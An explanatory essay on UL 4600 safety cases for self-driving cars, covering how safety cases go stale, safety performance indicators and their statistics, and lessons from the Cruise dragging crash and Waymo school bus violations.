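# Stale Safety Cases: UL 4600 and the Need for Field Feedback

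## What UL 4600 requires and why a safety case goes out of date

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence, such as test results, to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. The practice has its roots in the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain now need a safety case for approval, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases*. UL 4600 is a voluntary standard that applies the method to self-driving cars and other products that operate without human supervision.

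A company writes its safety case before release. After release, the software and the streets change, and engineers learn of hazards they had missed. Unless someone revises the safety case, it becomes stale, meaning that its claims or assumptions no longer match the system, its surroundings or its known hazards. The remedy in UL 4600 and the literature around it is field feedback, in which engineers use data from real operation, including incidents and near misses, to check and correct the safety case.

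### A safety case in miniature

Suppose a company claims that its driverless car avoids hitting pedestrians on city streets at up to 40 km/h. In a safety case, a claim is a statement that can be true or false. This one is too broad to test directly, so the company splits it into three sub-claims, which are that the car detects pedestrians in time, manoeuvres around them where there is room, and otherwise stops. Each sub-claim needs its own evidence, which holds only under certain assumptions.

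| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the evidence takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car detects a pedestrian at least 20 m away | Rates of missed pedestrians and false alarms on recorded drives | The recordings resemble the streets where the car will drive |
| It steers around the pedestrian where there is room | Simulations and test-track runs | Other road users behave like the simulated ones |
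| It stops where there is no room | Braking tests and the measured delay between detection and braking | A dry road and the software version under test |

The figures are illustrative, but the last row is based on the standard formula for stopping distance. A car at speed *v*, with a reaction delay *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s² on dry asphalt, the car needs about 16 m. Detection at 20 m leaves about 4 m to spare.

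The argument explains why the sub-claims, if true, together establish the main claim. Here it has an obvious gap, because it doesn't account for a child who runs out from behind a parked van 8 m ahead. The company must either slow the car near parked vans or admit that its claim does not cover the child. Finding such gaps is a major purpose of writing a safety case.

### What UL 4600 asks for and what it leaves open

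Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards body, published the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. UL (2020) credits Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist then at Edge Case Research, as its partner in developing the standard. A panel that included vehicle makers, insurers, government agencies, universities and a consumer group voted on the text. In March 2023, UL Standards & Engagement announced the third edition, which added examples for trucks (*Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The American National Standards Institute's web shop still listed it as the most recent edition in mid-2026.

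The standard mainly prescribes topics that a conforming safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, development tools, data integrity, the behaviour of people around the vehicle, and maintenance. For these topics, it provides long lists of "prompt elements", which are specific matters to consider. Many concern the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions of road, weather, speed and place in which the vehicle is meant to drive. The scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) calls the lists non-exhaustive and the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". It also extends the safety case beyond the vehicle to any infrastructure, services and support processes on which the vehicle's safety depends.

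For the pedestrian example, the draft the panel voted on called for at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). The draft left the manufacturer to decide how to run the tests and how many missed pedestrians are too many. UL states that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety, no acceptable levels of risk and no benchmarks for road-testing prototypes, and that it does not specify when release is ethical.

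This freedom extends to the definition of "safe", which in UL 4600 means having an acceptable risk after mitigation, as defined by the safety case itself. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the safety case's creator therefore has to define what "safe" means. The standard requires an independent assessor, but Koopman explains in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that this person may work for the same company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The development team's own experts do the substantive technical assessment, and the company need not publish the safety case.

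Conformance is evidence that a company has worked through the relevant topics in an orderly way, but it is weak evidence that any particular claim is true, so the requirements that apply after release matter a great deal. The safety case is supposed to continue throughout the system's life, and the standard mandates safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measured quantities with thresholds attached to claims. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) starts from this requirement.

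### How a safety case goes stale

Nearly everything in a safety argument can change. Ibrahim Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* lists what such an argument typically rests on: a particular design, configuration, and environment; a list of hazards; a claim that the list is sufficient; an estimate of each risk; and claims about the mitigations chosen and those rejected.

Software changes most often. In December 2025 Koopman (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) wrote to a mailing list of safety engineers that every software update, perhaps weekly, "potentially invalidates previous experience". The remark was about mileage statistics, where the problem is easy to quantify. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, its death rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show a rate no worse than one death per 100 million miles, roughly that of American traffic, the fleet needs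 some 300 million miles without a death. If each update restarts the count, no fleet will reach that total. An update to the seat heating presumably doesn't restart it, but somebody has to show which updates do and which don't.

A safety case has the same problem wherever it cites past driving or testing as evidence. Suppose the company in the example installs a new detection network that misses fewer pedestrians but takes 0.9 seconds to react instead of 0.5. The car now needs just over 20 m to stop, so the claim about stopping is false even though the evidence for detection has improved. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a "ripple effect", in which one change forces others elsewhere in the safety case, and engineers struggle to find them in badly structured documents.

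A wider ODD can also invalidate the safety case, even if the car doesn't change. If the company extends service to rainy days, and wet asphalt cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s², the original car needs 21 m to stop but detects pedestrians at 20 m. The company chooses to extend the ODD, and that decision can trigger a review. It gets no notice of other changes, such as a school opening on the route or electric scooters becoming popular.

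People can also gradually change how they run a system. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes this "practical drift" with the example of an aircraft that taxis autonomously. The safety target is no more than one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. To move traffic along in good weather, operators let the aircraft stray further from the centreline than the safety case allows. No accident follows, so the practice looks safe and spreads. Even if the looser limits raised departures to ten times the target rate, an airport could run 10,000 taxi operations and have a 90% chance of seeing none.

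Some claims in a safety case are false when it is written. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) examines a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, when another car threw a woman into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over towards the kerb with her underneath. Any safety case that treated pulling over as the safe response to a collision contained a false assumption from the start. Such a safety case has not gone out of date, but from the outside it looks the same as one that has, because either way operation reveals a mismatch between the document and what happens on the road.

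Some hazards appear nowhere in the safety case. If a car reliably stops for pedestrians, anyone can trap it and its passenger by standing in front of it. All three sub-claims in the example can still hold when this happens, because the danger comes from the mitigation working. UL 4600 does include reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse, so a careful team might have thought of this hazard, but the requirement only helps with hazards the team can foresee. Habli thinks total surprises are rare, though. He says the information usually exists somewhere before an accident, but is hard to find, complicated to analyse or low on somebody's list of priorities.

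### From maintenance to living safety cases

The idea that a safety case should be maintained throughout a system's life is older than self-driving cars. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace it to research at York and at the consultancy Adelard in the 1990s and 2000. Those early methods mostly lacked a way for operating data to feed into the safety argument without waiting for an engineer to revisit it.

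*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes a safety case that engineers monitor and revise throughout the system's life, with aviation as the example. The paper calls this a "dynamic safety case"; others call it a living safety case. Habli later described the scheme as a cycle in which engineers identify where the safety case is uncertain, tie each uncertainty to something measurable, monitor it, and analyse whether the data still support the related claims. They then respond by changing the system, the argument or both. Rules written in advance govern part of the response. For example, if traffic density rises above the level that the safety case assumed, a rule removes the branch of the argument that relied on the assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a set figure, another rule sends an engineer an urgent task to inspect the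 evidence.

This is hard to reconcile with the older view of approval, described by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, that having to update the argument after operation implies it was invalid to begin with. A company that holds this view has a reason not to look for evidence that its argument needs updating. Even *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which makes field data the main source of improvements to a vehicle's safety argument, insists that the argument must never be invalid after deployment. This leaves the question of how a company can honestly release a car based on an argument it expects to revise.

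Koopman argues in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that there will never be enough data at release to settle whether a car is safe enough, so the decision to deploy must rest on engineering rigour, testing, safety culture and field feedback together. Engineering rigour deals with the hazards engineers know about. Testing finds some they do not, but a company cannot drive 300 million miles before launch. In a good safety culture, people report problems and act on them, but this helps only after a problem has appeared. Rare surprises get past all three, so the company must also commit to collecting field feedback and using it to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

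This seems to me hard to dispute as a reason to collect field data. It is a weaker reason to release a car, because until the data arrive, other road users bear the remaining risk without having agreed to it. Feedback therefore cannot replace the first safety case, and *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering* (Johansson and Koopman, 2022) describes feedback for "an initially safe deployment".

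They also want to apply DevOps, the software practice in which the same team releases, monitors and corrects a product in a continuous loop, to safety standards as well as to individual vehicles. Current standards prescribe engineering practices whose effect on safety outcomes is often unclear. If engineers could trace the links from the safety case through the practices to what happens on the road, they could learn which practices to drop and which to add. In the pedestrian example, a run of late stops would then be evidence against both the claim about stopping and the process that let the slower software through.

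### Do authors of safety cases look only for good news?

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. She writes that people can always find a way to argue that something is safe, whether or not it is. They interpret evidence to confirm their goal, she argues, and if that goal is to prove a system safe, "they will focus on the evidence that shows it is safe". In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she concludes that certification should not rest on such arguments. She cites the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which, in her reading, investigators blamed primarily on the use of safety cases. The passage Habli quotes from the inquiry criticizes something slightly different, "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety".

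Leveson's alternative is a prescribed process. In a 2014 exchange, Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, told her that developers choose what to show the regulator under every regulatory regime. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, answered that a developer who must follow a set process has no such choice, so the bias cannot arise. She has a point where a proven process exists. For driverless cars, engineers are still working out the process, and somebody has to judge whether each step was done well, so the bias can still arise. UL 4600 is something of a compromise because its prompt lists limit developers' freedom to omit what is inconvenient.

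Defenders of safety cases take the objection seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias credible. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Field measurement partly answers this objection. For each claim, engineers decide in advance what observation would show it to be false, then look for it. Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy work through a safety case systematically to find what needs monitoring, a method that *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes as dialectic. Engineers who have written down how many late stops would refute a claim cannot easily explain those stops away afterwards. Leveson would presumably welcome the measuring, if not the argument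 attached to it, because she calls feedback channels critical and lists the assumption that systems stay static through their lifetime among the reasons safety efforts fail.

Field feedback protects a claim only after somebody has chosen to measure it, and the people who choose are usually the people who wrote the safety case. They also choose the threshold, for which UL 4600 sets no figure, and the comparison. Koopman warns in a post that companies have an incentive to cherry-pick the human drivers they compare themselves with, for instance by comparing low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk conditions. A hazard missing from the safety case has no indicator of its own, although a general record of incidents and complaints may still catch it. The definition of a failure can also affect whether the data support a claim. Denney and Pai propose to count how often the taxiing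 aircraft's vision system fails to disengage when it should, and they note that the count relies on a precise definition of a failed disengagement.

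## How to attach field measurements to safety claims and act on them

UL 4600 originally defined safety performance indicators (SPIs) as performance metrics related to safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) found this so general that people were tempted to apply the term to metrics with little bearing on safety. They defined an SPI more narrowly as a metric, supported by evidence, that uses a comparison with a threshold to "condition a claim in a safety case". The standard had adopted this definition by 2024, when Ratiu et al. quoted it in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*.

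### What makes a measurement an SPI

The metric is a value such as collisions per million km or maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. "Supported by evidence" means somebody measured the value instead of calculating it from theory. The threshold is a limit on the value, and the claim is the statement in the safety case that depends on the value staying within that limit. If the value crosses the threshold, engineers call this an SPI violation and treat the claim as false.

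A metric can test a safety claim only if it has a threshold. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be harmless in a car whose radar and lidar detect nearly all of those pedestrians, but unacceptable in a car that relies on the camera alone. The camera's threshold therefore has to come from the rest of the safety case.

A metric that isn't tied to a claim in the safety case is at best a key performance indicator (KPI). Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners. Passengers care about this, and jerky cornering might even correlate with more crashes, but it doesn't make any claim in the safety case false. If engineers believe a metric matters to safety but can't find the claim it belongs to, the safety argument probably has a gap.

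An SPI violation counts against the claim, but the claim can still be false when the SPI shows no violation, because an indicator seldom covers every way a claim can fail.

SPIs also differ from a car's onboard safety monitors, which track one vehicle and may shut it down within moments. An SPI checks the safety case, and some violations show up only in fleet-wide records. An SPI can be violated even when the onboard systems prevent harm. For example, if a car's emergency braking system activates every day, the claim that the car normally keeps a safe distance is false, even if the braking always works and nobody gets hurt.

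### Leading and lagging indicators

Collisions, injuries and near misses are lagging indicators, which record incidents that have already happened. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) attaches them to claims near the top of the safety case, such as the claim that the car avoids hitting pedestrians. Leading indicators, which give warning before harm occurs, belong to claims deeper in the argument, such as those about sensor faults or missed detections. Engineers can start measuring them in simulation and road tests.

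According to Ratiu and colleagues, note 16.2.2.6.2 of UL 4600 states that relying on lagging indicators alone is not acceptable. A crash count, for example, reveals a problem after somebody has been hurt, and crashes in a reasonably safe fleet are so rare that the count means little for years.

Leading indicators are useful only if they predict crashes. Prompt 6.5.1.3 therefore highly recommends that companies compare the predictions from leading indicators with later results from lagging ones, and recalibrate. An article in Traffic Technology Today says that automated vehicles have not yet produced enough data to establish these links. It adds that some warning signs may apply differently to computers and human drivers. For instance, a short following distance may be less dangerous in a car that reacts faster than a person.

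### Choosing claims and setting thresholds

Clause 16.1.1 requires the company to include SPIs in its safety case, and clauses 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 cover how to define them. A large safety case contains too many claims for each to have an indicator. Ratiu and colleagues ask for lagging indicators that catch every vehicle-level incident and near miss, leading indicators that give the company time to react, and some coverage of every important part of the argument. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose asking what could challenge each claim during operation, then monitoring for evidence that would support the challenge.

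For the claim about pedestrians, *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) suggests counting how often the car enters a buffer zone around a pedestrian, how often it fails to detect a pedestrian, and how often several sensors fail together. It also includes defects in maintenance and the design process. UL 4600 also highly recommends metrics for safety culture (prompt 5.6.1.3).

Choosing a threshold is mostly a statistical problem. In the example below, the company claims that its cars cause no more than one collision of a certain type per 100 million km, a budget that Koopman and Kane also use. It also claims that they miss no more than one pedestrian per 10,000 km.

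| Indicator | Distance driven | Count if the fleet exactly uses its budget | Observed count | Chance of a count at least this high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | 50 million km | 0.5 | 1 | 39% |
| Collisions | 50 million km | 0.5 | 3 | 1.4% |
| Missed pedestrians | 100,000 km | 10 | 20 | 0.3% |

The percentages assume that events happen independently and at a constant rate. The count then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* events is e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!, where λ is the expected number of events. With λ = 0.5, the chance of no collision is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so the chance of one or more is 39%.

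A single collision is therefore weak evidence against the claim. Three would be strong evidence, so the company might set its threshold there. But even if the cars caused five times as many collisions as the budget allows, the fleet would have a 54% chance of recording two or fewer in 50 million km and staying below the threshold.

A record with no collisions also proves little. As in the earlier calculation for deaths, the fleet would need to drive about 300 million km without a collision to reach 95% confidence, and an update may restart the count.

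*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents a middle way between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. In its example, a car has driven through the winter without a failure and now faces summer in the same city. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The method calculates the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety that is consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs and the driving record. In this case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. This is useful to a company that extends its service, but the software stays the same throughout, and the paper leaves updates to future work.

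The missed pedestrians provide clearer evidence after only a five-hundredth of the distance behind the collision figures. Twenty misses would be very surprising if the car met its budget. The assumption of independence is less reliable here, though, because one foggy morning could produce fifteen misses. Engineers have to allow for such clusters before they rely much on the 0.3%.

The company must also check how often misses lead to collisions. A car that uses its full budget of misses stays within its collision budget only if at most one miss in 10,000 leads to a collision. That ratio is another claim, and direct evidence for it accumulates slowly because collisions are rare.

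False alarms also add up. With 200 independent indicators, each with a 1.4% chance of crossing its threshold when the claim is true, engineers would face about three false alarms per review on average. A company could avoid them by loosening its thresholds, which is a reason not to let it set them alone. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, makes the regulator responsible for developing thresholds in consultation with the manufacturer.

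These probabilities fit poorly with a definition under which crossing a threshold makes a claim false, because three collisions make the claim very doubtful without refuting it. Benjamin Herd and colleagues propose a graded alternative in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. They divide opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and uncertainty is the remainder.

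They tried this on a simulated car that detects traffic cones. In testing, its detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. During the drives, the monitor examined ten video frames at a time and recorded a violation for any frame in which the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. Frames without violations raised belief in the claim slowly, while violations immediately shifted belief to disbelief, by more than ordinary Bayesian updating would. That is a sensible bias for a safety indicator, but the method treats successive groups of frames as independent, even though ten more frames of the same easy road add little new information.

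### Collecting the data

Counting missed pedestrians requires knowing where pedestrians were. The simulator in the cone experiment had the position of every cone, but on a real street, a car that misses a pedestrian has no record of the miss. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025), a review of research on continuous development for automated driving, describes systems that save data whenever two separate detection paths disagree about an object. This finds pedestrians that only one path detects. It doesn't find those that both miss, so the company also needs people to check a sample of recordings.

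Clause 16.3.1 covers the collection of violations and metric data, and note 9.1.4.6.3 requires the company to link SPI data to the configuration that produced them. Without that link, pooling data from different software versions can hide a problem in one of them. Suppose the old software drives 900,000 km and misses 90 pedestrians, exactly its budget, and the new version then misses 20 in its first 100,000 km, twice its budget. The pooled record shows 110 misses against a budget of 100, and a fleet operating exactly at the budgeted rate would have about a 17% chance of recording at least that many.

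Engineers can gather some data on a new software version before it controls a car. In shadow mode, the new version receives live sensor data and plans manoeuvres, but the car does not carry them out.

### From a violation to a response

Once a violation is reported, engineers have to find out whether it is part of a trend and what caused it. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), presenting UL 4600 to a mine safety group, say the root cause may lie in testing, operations, procedures or training data. Ratiu and colleagues want engineers to find the root cause of every violation, and they base the time allowed on the fleet's exposure, because a large fleet can repeat a dangerous error many times while engineers are still looking for the cause.

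The company can then change the safety case, the way it operates the cars, or the cars themselves. In the safety case, it can revise an argument, add a leading indicator that would have given earlier warning, or add a lagging indicator for a newly discovered hazard. In operation, it can lower speeds, shorten maintenance intervals, exclude some streets from the ODD or, in the extreme case, ground the fleet. Wagner and Carlan envisage grounding the fleet while the company diagnoses the cause and updates the system or its argument. Changes to the cars, which clause 16.3.2 covers, include new software and training data.

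These responses fit together in the earlier example, where a slower detection network left the car unable to stop in time at 40 km/h. Suppose late stops now exceed their threshold. Engineers sort them by software version and find that nearly all come from the new one. The company can cap speed at 30 km/h the same day, which cuts the stopping distance to about 13 m. It can then speed up the network and add an indicator for the delay itself, so that the next slow version shows up in testing. Prompt 14.6.2.2 calls for considering such an indicator before any late stops occur, since a company that assesses the safety impact of an update must also consider whether its SPIs need updating.

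Revising the argument is often the easiest of these responses, but a company can abuse it by raising the permitted number of late stops, which removes the violation without making pedestrians safer. A company that loosens the threshold needs new evidence that the car is still acceptably safe with more late stops.

### Estimating how much the risk has changed

A violation identifies a claim but doesn't show how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai address this with a risk model of their taxiing aircraft. The model links events such as obscured runway markings, through a series of protective barriers, to the aircraft leaving the side of the runway. One barrier disengages the vision system when it can no longer be trusted.

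This barrier works in 24 of 32 hypothetical flight tests, so its initial estimated reliability is 75%. After deployment, operators let the aircraft stray further before the vision system disengages. The barrier then fails four times in ten taxi operations by the original definition of failure. Denney and Pai insist on keeping that definition because the relaxed rule would count some failures as successes.

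Bayesian updating here amounts to pooling the two records, so the barrier has now worked 30 times out of 42, or 71%. The same data raise the estimated frequency of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. When Denney and Pai put both figures into the risk model, the chance of a runway departure rose by about half, from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations. The risk still counts as "low", so a company that looked only at risk categories would see no change.

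The operators then also delay emergency braking. The estimate rises to 24 per 100,000, fifteen times the baseline, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

The method is weak when samples are small. Denney and Pai set the barrier's threshold at two failures in ten operations, but a barrier that still worked 75% of the time would fail more than twice in 47% of such samples. Their prototype also passes only average values through the risk model, so the final figure looks more certain than it is. They suggest following the trend in relative risk over time, which seems better than reacting to any one estimate.

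### How the method fails

Ratiu and colleagues applied the same critical questioning to SPIs themselves, writing eleven "challenge claims" that each describe a way the method could fail. The broadest is that no set of indicators can detect every flaw in a safety case in an open and changing world. Others are that warnings may come too late, that engineers may not find the cause in time, and that the response may not work.

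No one can rule these failures out in advance, so the paper proposes eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor how well the indicators and the people acting on them perform. Two of them cover missing warnings. If a crash occurs or a high-level claim fails, and no indicator lower in the safety case had already crossed its threshold, the company needs better leading indicators.

Another meta-SPI detects overload, which occurs when an indicator records new violations before engineers have finished analysing the previous ones. A team that can analyse four violations a week but receives five will have a backlog of 52 after a year, and doubling the fleet may double the number of violations. The paper calls for immediate contingency measures during overload, since the company is operating cars with known but unexplained faults.

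Some failures appear only during diagnosis or after a repair. Engineers may find no conclusive cause, which suggests that the cars record too little data. Violations may continue with no pattern to explain them. A software fix may not stop the same violation from recurring, and new indicators may predict no better than the old ones. If violations continue even under operating restrictions, the paper recommends tighter restrictions and possibly grounding the fleet.

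The monitors for missing warnings can respond only after a crash or another high-level failure. If a claim has no indicator and its failure has not yet hurt anyone, all eight may show no problem. As a partial remedy, Clause 16.3.3 calls for companies to use data outside their SPIs to improve the SPIs' predictions. Ratiu and colleagues call their set incomplete, and in 2024 they had not yet validated it.

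### Keeping the safety case up with the software

Even when the indicators work, somebody has to revise the safety case, and this is slow. Nouri and colleagues cite an estimate that updating a safety case for one bug fix may take up to two weeks. They also report that the robotaxi developer AutoX said efficient validation tools let it update its software within two days. A company that releases software weekly but takes two weeks to revise its safety case for each release will soon be operating cars that the safety case doesn't describe.

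Part of the delay comes from working out which claims a change affects. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a literature review, found that companies still did this by hand, which was expensive and error-prone. The semi-automatic methods it examined flagged more of the safety case than the change had affected, so engineers have to inspect many sound claims to find the few that need work.

Several tools connect the safety case to the data. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* (Cârlan, 2023) presents a commercial product that continuously evaluates SPIs and updates the status of the claims attached to them. Denney and Pai's tool AdvoCATE shows in green or red whether each indicator meets its condition. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) stores the argument as a graph that software can search and update, so an engineer could look up every claim that depends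 on a given test.

Software can do this bookkeeping more easily than it can judge whether an argument still holds. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses persistent alerts to reopen the affected parts of a safety case, with automation handling low-impact claims and people handling high-stakes ones. There is little experience with any of this in service. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, still describes practical applications as scarce.

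Companies must also want to hear bad news. In the 2022 *SEAMS Keynote talk*, Koopman argues that the car industry has long maintained a "useful fiction" that vehicles are safe for life once deployed. Under that fiction, every field problem threatens a recall and somebody's reputation, so companies have often denied or played down the evidence. He wants engineers to handle automatically generated incident reports as routine daily work, not as mistakes to blame on somebody.

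## What robotaxi operation and vehicle rules show

A company that runs robotaxis collects most of the evidence about their failures. Field feedback therefore depends on what the cars record and what the company is willing to report. Both the recording and the reporting went wrong when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

### The Cruise crash and its repeats

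Another car had thrown the woman into the robotaxi's path. According to Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, the software did not detect her under the car after the impact, and the robotaxi dragged her 20 feet (6 m) while pulling over. Pulling over to clear the lane is sensible after most minor collisions, but it is safe only if nobody is trapped, and the software had no reliable way to check.

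Cruise then submitted a crash report that left out the dragging, which was the reason the software needed to change. Anyone relying on the report would have learned that a human driver had caused the crash and that the robotaxi had braked. Cruise lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually shut the company down.

The crash also shows why blame is a poor guide to what engineers should fix. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* proposes asking whether the car could have avoided the harm, regardless of who caused the situation. By that test, the first impact may have been unavoidable, but the car could have avoided the dragging, and a company that dismissed the crash as another driver's fault would have learned nothing from it.

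Eight months later, a Waymo robotaxi struck a metal barrier during a turn and, like the Cruise car, began to pull over. The barrier had caught on the car, and the car pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. Bauranov reports that the crash database of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, contains more cases from the following two years in which robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

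Bauranov concludes that companies are not learning from one another's failures. The evidence only partly supports this. The cases show that the industry had not eliminated a danger that everyone in it knew about. But Bauranov gives no count of these cases and no mileage, so they may have become rarer even as they continued. A repeat also doesn't show that a company ignored the first crash, since it may have tried a fix that failed.

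Existing American rules do little to spread such lessons. NHTSA can order a recall when vehicles of the same design share a defect, but a recall of one company's software doesn't require other companies to check theirs. Bauranov uses aviation's airworthiness directive as a model. In such a directive, the regulator describes an unsafe condition and requires every operator to show that it has dealt with it. A robotaxi directive might prohibit a car from driving on after a collision until it has confirmed that nobody is trapped. Each company would then test for the fault and correct it in its own way by a deadline.

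He also wants companies to report near misses, sensor failures and remote takeovers, with a confidential channel for some of this. Coordination should be easier than in aviation because there are few operators and their cars record what happened in detail, but NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

The directive would be difficult to write. A draft of the new UN rules on automated driving called for "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, objected that such an agent may take a long time to arrive. A stopped robotaxi can also block a fire engine. If a company stops assuming that pulling over is safe and assumes instead that staying stopped is safe, it will need field data on the new assumption too.

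### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Bauranov writes that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in the 2025–26 school year. Waymo issued a software recall over the problem.

A crash rate would not have revealed that robotaxis were illegally passing stopped school buses, because passing a bus without hitting a child does not count as a collision. The violations do refute a claim that the cars obey the law around school buses. They are also a useful leading indicator because they warn of a rare and severe accident.

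To work out how often the cars fail, engineers need to know how many stopped buses the cars met, as well as the number of violations. If, for illustration, the fleet met 10,000 stopped buses and illegally passed 20, its failure rate would be 0.2%. If a software update changed nothing, the fleet would still have about an even chance of handling the next 350 buses without a violation. Engineers would need about 1,500 buses without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 0.2%. A few weeks without a violation after a recall are therefore weak evidence that the recall worked.

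Staged tests with a real bus can supply encounters faster, but they are better at showing that the car can handle a known situation than at finding a combination of glare, parked cars and flashing lights that the engineers didn't think of. Until there is enough evidence that the repair works, a company can keep its cars off certain streets when school buses are running. The company loses some business, but the restriction protects children in the meantime.

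Neither example shows whether the company's safety case was stale, because that depends on what the document claimed. A safety case might have included the right claim with a poor indicator, or a good indicator whose warnings nobody acted on. Outsiders usually can't tell from the cars' failures which part of the process failed.

### Average safety and concentrated risk

Waymo had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, with two deaths, according to Bauranov, who calls this somewhat better than the rate for American drivers. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports a national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, 200 million miles would produce 2.4 deaths on average.

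The difference between 2 and 2.4 means very little. If Waymo's true rate equalled the national one, it would have a 57% chance of recording two deaths or fewer. The 95% confidence interval around its observed rate runs from about 0.12 to 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles, so its true rate could be anywhere from a tenth of the national average to three times that average.

The comparison is also uneven. The national figure includes drunk drivers, old cars and rural roads, which make a new robotaxi in a city look good. But it divides deaths by the mileage of all vehicles, whereas a fleet's record may include every fatal crash involving one of its cars, even if another vehicle caused it. That makes the robotaxi look worse. Koopman writes that no company yet has enough data for a statistically credible conclusion about deaths.

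Less severe crashes are more common, so they can support firmer conclusions sooner if the comparison is fair. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, explain that researchers need the fleet's mileage as well as its crashes, and human crash rates from the same places and similar times. In San Francisco, human drivers had a lower crash rate in one company's early test areas than in the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved into busier districts, and the human crash rate where it drove was more than 30% above the county's. Robotaxis that drove exactly as well as the people around them would have appeared more than 30% worse if researchers had kept using the county average.

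NHTSA requires companies to report crashes above certain severity thresholds but not how far their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from those reports alone. Scanlon and colleagues say that only Waymo has voluntarily published both its crashes and its mileage, broken down by small map areas, in a form that researchers can download. Waymo deserves credit for this, particularly compared with Tesla, whose incident summaries Bauranov describes as redacted. But Waymo still controls data that other people need to check its claims. Scanlon and colleagues also ask for peer review and access for independent researchers.

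Waymo has also proposed judging its cars against a model driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, a stricter standard than the average motorist, who may be tired or looking at a phone. Koopman objects that the model covers only what happens once a conflict is visible. A careful person slows down beside a crowded playground before any child steps into the road. A car that doesn't may be going too fast when a child steps out, even if it then reacts perfectly.

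His larger objection is to relying on an average. He asks readers to imagine that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings, hit by cars speeding through red lights. The average would improve by three quarters, yet few people would call the cars acceptable. He calls such patterns, in which incidents share a cause, a place or a group of victims, "risk hot spots".

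About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022. If automated cars tripled pedestrian deaths but eliminated all others, total deaths would fall from about 40,000 to about 22,500. Passengers would receive the whole benefit, while about 15,000 more pedestrians would die each year.

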